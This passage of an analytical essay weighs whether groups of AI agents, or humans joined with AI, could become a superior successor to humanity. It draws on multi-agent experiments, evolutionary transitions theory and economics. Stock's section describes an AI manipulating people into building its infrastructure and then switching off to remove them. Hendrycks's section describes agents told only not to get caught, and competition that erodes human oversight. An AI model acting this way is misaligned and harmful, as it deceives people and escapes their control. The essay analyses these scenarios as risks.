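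A positive score can mislead too. Suppose ten unrelated shops each have weekly sales that vary along a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 with the previous week's. This week's total gives 1.20 bits of information about next week's total, while the shops taken one at a time give about 0.06 bits each, or 0.61 altogether. The score is +0.59, which passes the test for a whole that is more than the sum of its parts, even though the total is only the ten shops' sales added together.

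This happens because predicting a total requires all ten figures, whether or not the shops affect one another. Researchers can guard against it by comparing the score with one from scrambled data that preserves each part's behavior but breaks the links between parts. Riedl and Rosas advise them to rule out this and other explanations before claiming that interaction produced the synergy.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

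*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

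Agents that think alike do badly in this game. If the total is 50 too high and all ten agents lower their guesses by 10, the total falls by 100 and is now 50 too low. If they all then raise their guesses by 10, it is 50 too high again. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity with an occupation, a personality and values. In the third condition, the agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

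He applied the practical test to the group's total error and measured the synergy between pairs of agents in predicting their next guesses. He measured alignment by how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's later error. He also used a separate statistical model to check whether individual agents kept to consistent roles, such as always guessing low.

Synergy appeared in all three conditions. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, since only about 3.5 per cent passed the practical test individually at the usual 5 per cent threshold, no more than expected by chance. The group's error is also a total, like the shops' sales, so the finding depends heavily on comparisons with scrambled data. Riedl ran several of these comparisons, and the pooled result held in each.

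The overall success rate did not differ significantly between conditions, but the agents coordinated differently. Personas made their roles more distinct, and the instruction to think about others made them more distinct still. Alignment was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona groups and clearly positive in the groups with the instruction.

The combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success, although neither helped on its own. Each raised the estimated benefit of the other by 27 per cent (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets the redundancy as alignment on a shared goal and the synergy as complementary roles. That makes sense for this game, where ten agents in complete agreement overshoot the target and ten that merely differ have no reason to converge on it. The result is still a correlation from one artificial task, and the evidence that the instruction improved performance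 by increasing synergy fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl says he did not test whether a team beats a single agent, and on this task the team would probably lose. A single agent that chose the entire number itself could find a target between 1 and 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the range each time. Most of the difficulty comes from dividing the job among ten agents that can't talk to each other. In preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Human groups also do worse at the game as they grow, though they can solve it reliably by settling into specialised roles.

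### When more agents make things worse

A fair comparison between a group and a single agent must give both the same budget, because ten agents cost more to run than one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using nine models, six benchmarks and four ways of organising a team. On average, teams scored 0.3 per cent below single agents, but the results ranged from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse.

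Teams did best at financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The work was easy to divide. One agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

Teams of agents did worst at planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and doing the crafting, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Single agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time, while agents that worked independently and then pooled their outputs succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

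Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that adding agents stops improving results once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. If the rule is right, groups will matter less as models improve. But the statistical relationship behind it disappears after a correction for results that aren't independent, and the rule worked poorly in a new setting. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested it on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. They compared one agent with a team of three, made up of a planner that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an adviser on company policy.

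The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while typically using 5.5 times as much text. But the team was badly built. The planner never saw the descriptions of the tools it told the database agent to use, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly. Yang and Shi had designed a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. Their result is good evidence against assuming that a team will help, but weak evidence about how well a competent team would do.

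*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) offers a theory of why groups of agents fail. Similar agents make the same mistakes, messages lose information, and an agent can read only so much text at once. Because of this reading limit, a large group needs a hierarchy. In the simplest version, agents vote in groups of three, each group passes its majority verdict up, and the next level combines those verdicts in threes, again by majority.

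Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55 per cent of the time. Its edge is the gap between how often it is right and how often it is wrong, here 10 percentage points. While the edge is small, each level of voting multiplies it by roughly:

α = γ × (1.5 − 0.5ρ)

Here ρ is the probability that all three voters vote as one and so share any mistake, and γ is the fraction of the edge that remains after a message is passed on. If readers misunderstand 5 per cent of messages, γ is 0.9. The hierarchy amplifies a weak signal when α is above 1. When α is below 1, each level makes the group less accurate, and a deep enough hierarchy does no better than a coin toss.

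| Shared votes | Misread messages | α | One agent | 243 agents (5 levels) | 59,049 agents (10 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1.26 | 55% | 65% | 87% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.94 | 55% | 54% | 53% |

Even the better hierarchy levels off at 97 per cent, because errors in the last round of messages remain. Tripling the number of agents multiplies the edge by 1.26 at first. Ignoring the resources used by messages, the group therefore beats a single agent on the same budget only if tripling the single agent's budget would multiply its edge by less than 1.26. Liu and colleagues checked the theory against simulations that shared its assumptions, not against real language models. The theory explains the failures well, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how a particular group will perform.

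Without a comparison at equal cost, we can't tell whether organisation or the amount spent produced the proof in the Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI attributes nearly all of its later mathematics papers to single agents, which suggests that most of those results didn't need a group.

### Human groups

Human groups have the same problems. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups information about candidates for a student office. They gave some facts to every member and divided the others, which together showed who was best, among the members. Between them, the members had all the information, but they tended to discuss what everyone already knew, and they chose the best candidate much less often than groups whose members had all seen everything.

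Some groups gain more from working together than others. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including puzzles, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. In the first of two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, much as general intelligence does for individuals. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took fairly equal turns in conversation.

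In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported very different results from three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and turn-taking made no difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-examined the published data and judged the evidence for a single factor weak. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) then analysed 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It supported the factor again and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. Riedl led that analysis and Woolley was a co-author, so it is not an independent check, but it drew on far more groups than the critics had.

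This dispute is about why some groups do better than others. Even if Woolley is entirely right, a group could score highly on collective intelligence and still do worse than its best member working alone. The factor also describes small groups of people who had mostly just met. An AI would have to exceed organisations like universities and chip manufacturers, which have records, rules and decades of practice at combining their specialists' work.

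### People working with AI

If people and AI did best together, the most capable system would always include humans, roughly like Sutton's "augmented humans." Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) tested whether they do in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was modest, about 0.23 standard deviations.

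Where people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people overruled good advice as well as bad. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results involved creative work. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. If the pattern holds, there are now more tasks on which adding a person makes the result worse.

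More recent work by Riedl and Ben Weidmann looks more encouraging. As Riedl and Rosas summarise it, people answered questions alone and with an AI's help, and they did better with the AI even on questions it could not answer by itself. Skill at working with the AI was distinct from skill at answering alone, and depended on how well people could infer what others think. For someone with none of that ability, the estimated benefit of having the AI was zero.

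Riedl and Rosas treat this improvement as synergy, arguing that an AI that can't solve a question gives almost no information about the answer. But a wrong answer can still be informative. A person who knows that an AI is unreliable on a topic can rule out the option it recommends, and a failed attempt may contain a useful step. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI prompts someone to remember a fact, since the person would not have recalled it otherwise. That follows from their definition, but most people mean much more when they say a whole is greater than its parts.

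Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" differently, to mean that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. A pair can easily have informational synergy without meeting this standard. Suppose the AI alone would get 90 per cent of a test right, and its help raises a person's score from 50 to 70 per cent, partly on questions neither could answer alone. The pair has informational synergy but would score higher by submitting the AI's answers.

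### What a superior whole needs

Synergy does not in itself make a system better than a rival. Suppose two people each know half of the combination to a safe. They can open it only by putting the halves together, while a third person who knows the whole combination can open it alone, even when one of the pair is ill. Riedl and Rosas call synergy fragile, and redundancy robust, because synergy makes a system dependent on all the parts involved.

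The advantage of copying AI models looks smaller in this light. Identical copies given identical information would carry only redundant information and repeat one another's mistakes. They become useful to one another once they differ, which doesn't require different models. The financial analysts in Kim's experiment ran on the same model but had read different things. Riedl's agents differed because of a paragraph describing who they were supposed to be. How much such differences help is an open question, since a million copies with different reading lists may still share the original's blind spots.

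Differences help only among agents that pursue the same goal and can share their findings without losing much. AI systems may have a large advantage over people here, because one agent can send another its complete working notes in a moment. The recipient still has to read them, however, and the limit on how much it can take in at once is one of the constraints in Liu's theory.

A group of AI agents that met all these conditions would still have to beat its best member on the same budget, as the financial analysts did. To exceed humanity's organised work, it would also have to beat institutions, and none of the experiments on groups of agents made that comparison. A proper test would give an AI group and a well-run laboratory without AI the same unsolved problem, with similar money and time.

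A single mind could also win such a test. Liu and colleagues prove that no hierarchy that passes up summaries could do better than one decision-maker who read everything the group's members had produced and made the best use of it. People need committees, departments and journals partly because nobody can read everything. An AI that could take in far more at once would have less need of them, and might exceed organised civilisation as one very large mind.

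## What would make many minds and machines one self-sustaining successor

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof exchanged messages for 88 hours, and then the run ended. However much synergy the group had, it depended on OpenAI's staff and suppliers to replace failed chips, pay for electricity and start another group like it. A successor to humanity would have to survive damage, maintain its own parts, and reproduce or at least renew itself, all without human help.

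Several times in evolution, separate living things became one living thing that can do this. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave these cases a common theory in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They noticed that in many of them, things that could once replicate on their own could later replicate only as part of a larger whole. For example, the distant ancestors of a skin cell lived alone and divided whenever they could, but a skin cell's genes now reach the next generation only through the eggs or sperm of the body it belongs to.

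### How cells became organisms

In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) defines an individual as a stable, physically discrete thing whose interdependent parts work towards common reproductive goals with little conflict. He divides the evolution of such individuals into three overlapping stages: a group forms, something keeps it stable, and its members specialise until they can no longer live apart.

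Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so all their cells carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. A liver cell leaves no offspring of its own, but it passes on its genes by keeping the body alive. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when evolution favours this kind of sacrifice:

b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings a helper rears, c is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and r is its genetic relatedness to each. Among identical cells, both values of r are 1, so helping spreads whenever b is greater than c. The same holds in an insect colony whose queen mates with only one male, because a worker is equally related to siblings and offspring, at one half. If every egg had a different father, relatedness to siblings would fall to a quarter, and a worker would have to rear more than two extra siblings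 for each offspring she gave up. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that insect colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only under strict monogamy.

Shared interests allow an extreme division of labour, but they don't eliminate conflict. A mutated cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop can produce a tumour. In some bees, ants and wasps, some workers try to lay eggs and others stop them, which biologists call worker policing.

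Animals arose from groups of related cells, and insect colonies from groups of related insects. Biologists call these fraternal transitions. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as when one ancient microbe took in another that became the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Kinship can't align the interests of unrelated partners, so they have to come to reproduce together. A union of people and AI would be an egalitarian transition.

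### Rainey's human–AI individual

Selection can't shape groups until groups reproduce, which makes it hard to see how group reproduction could evolve. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks the environment can provide group reproduction at first, and calls this ecological scaffolding. His *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) illustrates it with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and one green. Experimenters put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 wells furthest from yellow and started two new wells from each survivor. The communities were still yellow after 35 rounds. When the experimenters chose the survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

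The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate, so the result came entirely from the experimenters' rule. Rainey expects that continued selection would favour bacteria that kept the mixture stable by themselves. Theoretical models support this prediction, but the experiment did not show it.

He proposes a similar scaffold for people and AI. If a law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's, each family line would have its own line of AI. Pairs of person and device that did well would leave more children, each with a copy, and natural selection would act on the pair as a unit. Rainey does not recommend such a law, and worries that a state or religious group could use it to pass on its own goals. He thinks hammers and other tools are poor candidates for such a partnership because they hardly respond to their users, while an AI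 can learn from a person and change her behaviour.

The analogy with cells is weakest on reproduction. People have children without AI, and companies copy their models regardless of who has children. Heredity is also weak. Rainey writes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as one unit if babies received all their microbes from their mothers and none from anyone else afterwards. A device that downloads the same update as millions of others doesn't meet that condition. A child's AI will probably resemble a stranger's AI of the same year far more than the one her parents used at her age.

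Human generations are also long. The 35 rounds of bacterial selection took 70 days, but 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. Developers could replace the AI hundreds of times in that period. People may well come to depend on AI quickly, as Rainey predicts, but through habit and learning rather than because dependent families have more children.

Division of labour fits better, an idea that Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg developed in a 2025 opinion article (opening reproduced in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). They imagine an AI spread throughout society that functions as a unit but does not copy itself. People would supply reproduction and energy while the AI handled information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). People already leave some of this work to machines,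 including part of their memory and planning. But someone who loses her phone can still feed herself, whereas a liver cell can no longer live on its own.

There is also little to restrain conflict. An app can make money for its owner by keeping a teenager awake, and the owner and the teenager have no shared offspring that would make harming her bad for the owner too. Laws and competition restrain such conflicts to some extent, as policing does among bees, but they don't remove the difference in interests.

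Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that an AI that never reproduces can't by itself create a new evolutionary individual with humans and can only change the conditions under which humans evolve. He also considers AI systems that reproduce independently and become partners of humans, and he returns to the case of inherited devices.

His most plausible example is a company. Companies vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the owners could copy the system, hire people in another city and get a second company much like the first, as restaurant chains already do to some extent with manuals. Markets would then favour companies that produced faithful and successful copies. Copying companies would also avoid the problem of slow human generations, because a company could open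 a branch within months. Thore Schönfeldt at the University of Vienna, whom Rainey thanks for ideas about businesses, develops this possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*.

In this version, though, the AI passes from parent company to offspring, while each new company recruits its staff from outside, so the staff would be closer to nutrients than to cells. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

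### Whether a successor has to reproduce

The same objection applies to whole societies. Yohay Carmel asks in *Human societal development* (2023) whether human society is becoming a superorganism. According to Nejad Kourki's *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025), Carmel judges this by the number of members, their specialisation and their inability to live apart. People have moved a long way from forager bands on these measures, and Carmel tentatively treats today's global network as the latest stage. Nejad Kourki replies that depending on one another does not make people parts of something that reproduces. He follows the biologist Daniel McShea, who argues that selection can favour things that last, grow or reproduce, but that only selection among reproducers builds adaptations as complex as an animal's. Societies mostly last or grow rather than reproduce. Rainey agrees that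 one society replacing another is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones than like a beehive producing new hives.

A successor might not need to reproduce, however. One AI system that repaired its hardware, stored backups and improved its own design could last for a very long time without offspring, so failing the biologists' test doesn't rule out succession. But such a system would lack the process that made organisms so well integrated, in which animals whose cells worked against one another died and others took their place. A single worldwide system would have no others to replace it, so it would have to prevent internal conflicts by design.

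Copies of one AI model are as alike as cells in a body, but that likeness doesn't guarantee cooperation. Hamilton's rule concerns genes that spread by helping copies of themselves, whereas two copies of a model with opposing instructions will work against each other, as AlphaZero did in every game it played against itself. Sutton's fear that a returning copy might bring back hidden goals resembles the problem of cancer. Rainey points out that some cancers have become independent lineages. A facial tumour that began in one Tasmanian devil now spreads from animal to animal.

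An integrated system that reproduces itself need not be an impressive mind. An oak, for example, reproduces as a unit but cannot do mathematics. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, therefore asks what further organisation would make a human–AI individual a cognitive one. The Navier–Stokes group had the opposite shortcoming, since it was very good at mathematics but did not reproduce.

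### The global brain

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin looked forward to people becoming part of a larger mind, a prospect many see as a loss. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he described human thought as a layer forming around the Earth, the noosphere. He expected it to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, in which people would become more fully themselves.

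Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gave the idea a mechanism that doesn't depend on theology. In his account of the global brain, people and computers joined by the internet act as a nervous system for the planet. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed a web that would learn from its users. Links that people often followed would grow stronger, neglected ones would weaken, and shortcuts would appear between pages that people visited one after another, much as connections in a brain change with use. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers's argument about the singularity, Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on interaction with the world, and that a superhuman intelligence is more likely to develop across the network than inside an isolated machine.

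Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply a similar view to AI agents in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. All three belong to a research team at Google, and James Evans also co-wrote the paper that called large models cultural technologies. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. They consider the Sumerian system of grain accounts more intelligent than the scribe who kept them, because he did not understand what it did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working in changing combinations, with intelligence "growing like a city".

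Their evidence from AI concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In earlier work by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, these steps often resembled a debate among several points of view. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to argue this way, and the pattern became more common when models were rewarded only for correct answers.

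This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but the debate takes place inside one model, so the evidence is equally consistent with a single very large mind that argues with itself. It also gives no reason to think the participants must include people. Evans and colleagues say humans will remain "in the loop", but they expect agents eventually to number in the trillions. With eight billion people and one trillion agents, people would be less than 1 per cent of the participants.

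One proposal is to govern a society of people and AI systems through institutions, with AI systems in different branches of government and in companies checking one another. The proposal compares these institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "jury" are defined roles, whoever fills them. That makes the system robust, but it also means AI could fill every role. Keeping people involved would depend on a rule that reserves some roles for them.

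A global brain that contains humanity could also be its successor, depending on who makes the decisions. If the people in it still choose its goals and can change course, it is human civilisation with better tools. But if its AI components decide what people learn, where they work and what happens to the planet's resources, they have displaced people, even though everyone is still part of it.

Rainey and Hochberg's comparison with the complex cell shows how this could happen. One partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily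 threatening", because in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more stable kinds of life. His reassurance is about the stability of the whole, however, and doesn't cover how the parts would fare.

### What AI still needs from people

In 2026 AI could not keep running without people, whoever made the decisions. People mine and refine the metals, build the power stations and data centres, run the chip factories, lay the cables and replace parts that fail. Much of this work depends on a few specialised organisations. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers.

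AI data centers are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. These projects all need sites, grid connections and construction crews.

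Robots do only a small part of this work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most repeat programmed movements in spaces engineers have arranged around them, and technicians install and repair them. A few warehouses and car factories had begun using humanoid robots by 2025, but repairing a flooded mine would require a much more capable machine than carrying boxes across a warehouse does.

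The share of work that robots can do is a poor guide to whether AI could manage without people. Suppose making a chip from raw materials takes 1,000 different jobs and machines can do 990 of them. Without people to do the other ten, no chips get made. An AI could keep running on its existing hardware for a while, but if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would still work after seven years and about 12 per cent after twenty. More efficient software could let the AI run for longer on fewer chips, but it wouldn't stop the hardware from wearing out.

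### How long people would stay useful

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks this dependence gives a superintelligent AI a good reason to keep people. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, a Live Science extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, he imagines what such an AI would want humans to do. It would have them build power stations, make chips and memory, mine rare earths and put AI in charge of their weapons, while believing it was all their own idea. He says people are already doing this, and "we're pretty cheap too". He also thinks AI has little reason to compete with humans for the Earth's surface, since it does best in a cold vacuum and could use the far greater resources of space.

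His argument about space is weaker than it looks. A vacuum is cold but carries no heat away, so a computer in space can cool itself only by radiation, while many data centres on Earth cool themselves with large amounts of water. An AI that could mine and build in space would also lose its main reason for needing human miners and builders.

People could stop being useful to AI on Earth as well, as Stock shows in a scenario for how an AI might get rid of humanity, though he does not expect it to happen. The AI waits a hundred years while people build robots to run the factories and train them to do everything humans now do. People come to rely on AI for transport, food, trade and medicine. Then, without warning, it switches itself off worldwide. The plan works because by then AI no longer needs people, but they have come to need it.

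Stock's case for safety therefore holds only until machines can do the remaining jobs at an acceptable cost. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1918, when farmers could not do without them, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors had replaced them. While people are still needed, that need might also bring them wages and bargaining power, but an AI that needed miners and chip engineers would not necessarily need everyone else.

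Mitochondria have lasted well over a billion years in their subordinate role because almost every complex cell still needs them. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Anna Karnkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes at least one exception, a microbe from a chinchilla's gut that has no mitochondria. It gets its energy differently, and its ancestors acquired bacterial genes that took over the mitochondrion's last essential function.

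## Why greater capability would, or would not, displace humans

An AI that could run factories by itself would no longer need people, but people might still own the factories and decide what they made. Sutton's fourth premise, that over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power, implies that people would lose that control. Whether they would depends largely on what "gain" means. A trading program that turns a bank's million dollars into two million has gained resources in one sense, but it hasn't displaced anyone, because the bank owns the money and can switch the program off.

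### Clever people and powerful people

Intelligence does not reliably lead to power, since the most intelligent people do not run the world. The economist Jay Zagorsky reported in 2007 that Americans with higher intelligence scores earned more, but after allowing for other factors he found no detectable link between intelligence and wealth. Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no say in who controls the atom bombs or the nation states, and that majority must include many intelligent people. Law, property and force restrain capable people along with everyone else. For example, a brilliant accountant who steals from her employer is likely to face arrest.

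One reply is that people differ too little in intelligence for this to be a fair test. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares species instead. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. He quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who sees "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". But gorillas did not build humans, train them or write their laws, so the comparison leaves out most of the advantages people start with.

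An accountant, however intelligent, is easy to restrain because there is only one of her. She has to sleep, she can't be in two cities at once, and she would need thousands of allies to defy a government. An AI that could run as a million copies would not need to recruit anyone. And if auditors, police and judges came to rely on AI for most of their work, the law's ability to restrain AI would depend partly on AI itself. Human history shows that intelligence isn't sufficient for power while other people enforce the laws, but people may not always do that work.

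### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks describes a way for AI to gain power without wanting it. Natural selection, he points out, doesn't depend on genes. It operates wherever three conditions hold:

- **Variation**: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users adapt AI agents to different jobs, so the agents differ in their skills, goals and constraints.
- **Retention**: each version resembles the one before. Developers modify earlier models, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. Biologists would call this inheritance, but it concerns what one AI passes to the next, not what humanity passes to AI.
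- **Differential fitness**: some variants spread more than others. Customers buy more of them, or competitors copy them.

These conditions are easier to meet than Rainey's because retention doesn't require reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it grew slow and incompatible with newer websites. Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread without reproduction.

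He expects competition to reward agents with fewer scruples. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of one told never to break it, plus some illegal ones. Selection can quickly make such agents common or rare, depending on the rules of the market. If 1 per cent of agents have the looser rule and spread 10 per cent faster than the rest in each generation, they will be the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if companies update their agents monthly. If inspections and fines instead make them spread 10 per cent more slowly, they will fall from 1 per cent of agents to fewer than one in ten thousand after 44 generations.

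Hendrycks accepts that people could counteract selection, though he thinks it would take unprecedented coordination. He also expects competition to weaken human oversight. For example, a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year stops checking each one, then lets it plan whole campaigns, and eventually gives it a bank account and the power to hire. When the company cuts its budget, the agents integrated into its daily operations survive, while those that are easier to remove do not. None of this requires people or the agents to intend it.

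His conclusion that the winners will be "selfish" is less secure, because he uses the word broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense. His examples include a lion that kills another male's cubs and an AI that takes someone's job, which he says is often behaving selfishly even if it doesn't intend to. Agents that succeed in this way could still be motivated to cooperate with people, just as dogs have spread across the world largely by being agreeable to humans.

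His evidence from the history of AI is stronger. Engineers could inspect the rules that the chess computer Deep Blue followed in 1997. The learning systems that replaced such programs do far more, but even their developers understand them less well. Developers accepted this tradeoff because better performance won them customers and prestige. This is good evidence that competition erodes oversight, but not that the resulting systems will take resources for themselves.

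### What an hour of human work would be worth

Competition with AI also caps what people can earn. Suppose an AI rents for $1 an hour and makes 2 units of some good in that time, while a person makes 1. The AI makes each unit for $0.50, so no employer will pay the person more than $0.50 an hour to make it.

Economists' standard answer is that such a person would still have something to sell. Under the principle of comparative advantage, people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything, as long as they specialise in what they are least bad at. Suppose there is a second good, of which the AI makes 4 units an hour and the person again makes 1. An hour of her work on that good is worth only $0.25, so she makes the first good and earns $0.50. With that she can buy 2 units of the second good, twice what she could have made in that hour.

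She is better off trading, but if she needs $2 for each hour she works to pay for food and rent, she is still $1.50 short. Comparative advantage guarantees that she has something to sell, but she may not earn enough from it to live on, just as farm horses had a comparative advantage but their work didn't cover the cost of their feed.

The most she can earn in competition with AI is the AI's rental price multiplied by her output relative to the AI's, at whichever task makes that ratio highest:

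| AI's rent per hour | Person half as productive | Person equally productive | Person four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

Her wage therefore holds up if AI stays expensive, perhaps because chips or electricity are scarce. It also holds up if there is work that AI can't do at all, or that customers want a human to do, because the limit on pay shown in the table doesn't apply to that work.

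Cheap AI would also lower the price of some of what she buys. Suppose she spends $0.80 of her $2 on goods made by AI and $1.20 on housing, food and energy. If the AI's rent drops to 10 cents and its goods become cheaper in proportion, her living costs fall to $1.28, but the most she can earn falls to 5 cents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that the $1.20 could rise, because AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. It also presents a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task, so good wages in the early years would be weak evidence of good wages later.

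If she owns two of the machines, she can live on the $2 an hour they bring in rent without working, even though her skills are the same. Redistribution could do as much for people who own nothing. In an economy of 100 people and 1,000 machines, each renting for $1 an hour, suppose the people together have $150 an hour less than they need. A 15 per cent tax on the machines' $1,000 an hour in rent would cover the shortfall.

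*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could lead to lost jobs, and then to people being unable to afford to survive. In the example, this happens only if those people own no machines and nobody taxes those who do. An economy full of cheap AI could easily afford to support everyone. But shares have value only if courts enforce shareholders' rights, and benefits last only as long as the government keeps paying them, so people's security would depend on the state.

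### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets may not keep serving people as AI becomes more capable. In their account, these institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't function without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies have to pay people and then please them as customers. Dependence on people has constrained even dictators, who need a security force willing to carry out their orders.

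AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people without any AI system rebelling. Companies would replace workers to cut costs, and governments would replace officials and soldiers to keep up with rival states. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would lose little by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The 15 per cent tax would feed everybody, but it would also give the government leverage over everyone who lived on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have made up for their economic weakness by depending more on politics.

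They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a creed that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems pass to one another would not depend on people in this way. A small early case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the text used to train later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

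Displacement could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs. The mild form might be hard for people to notice because their incomes would be rising.

Oil wealth doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was already a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No state has ever been able to do without its people altogether, so the theory has never been tested directly.

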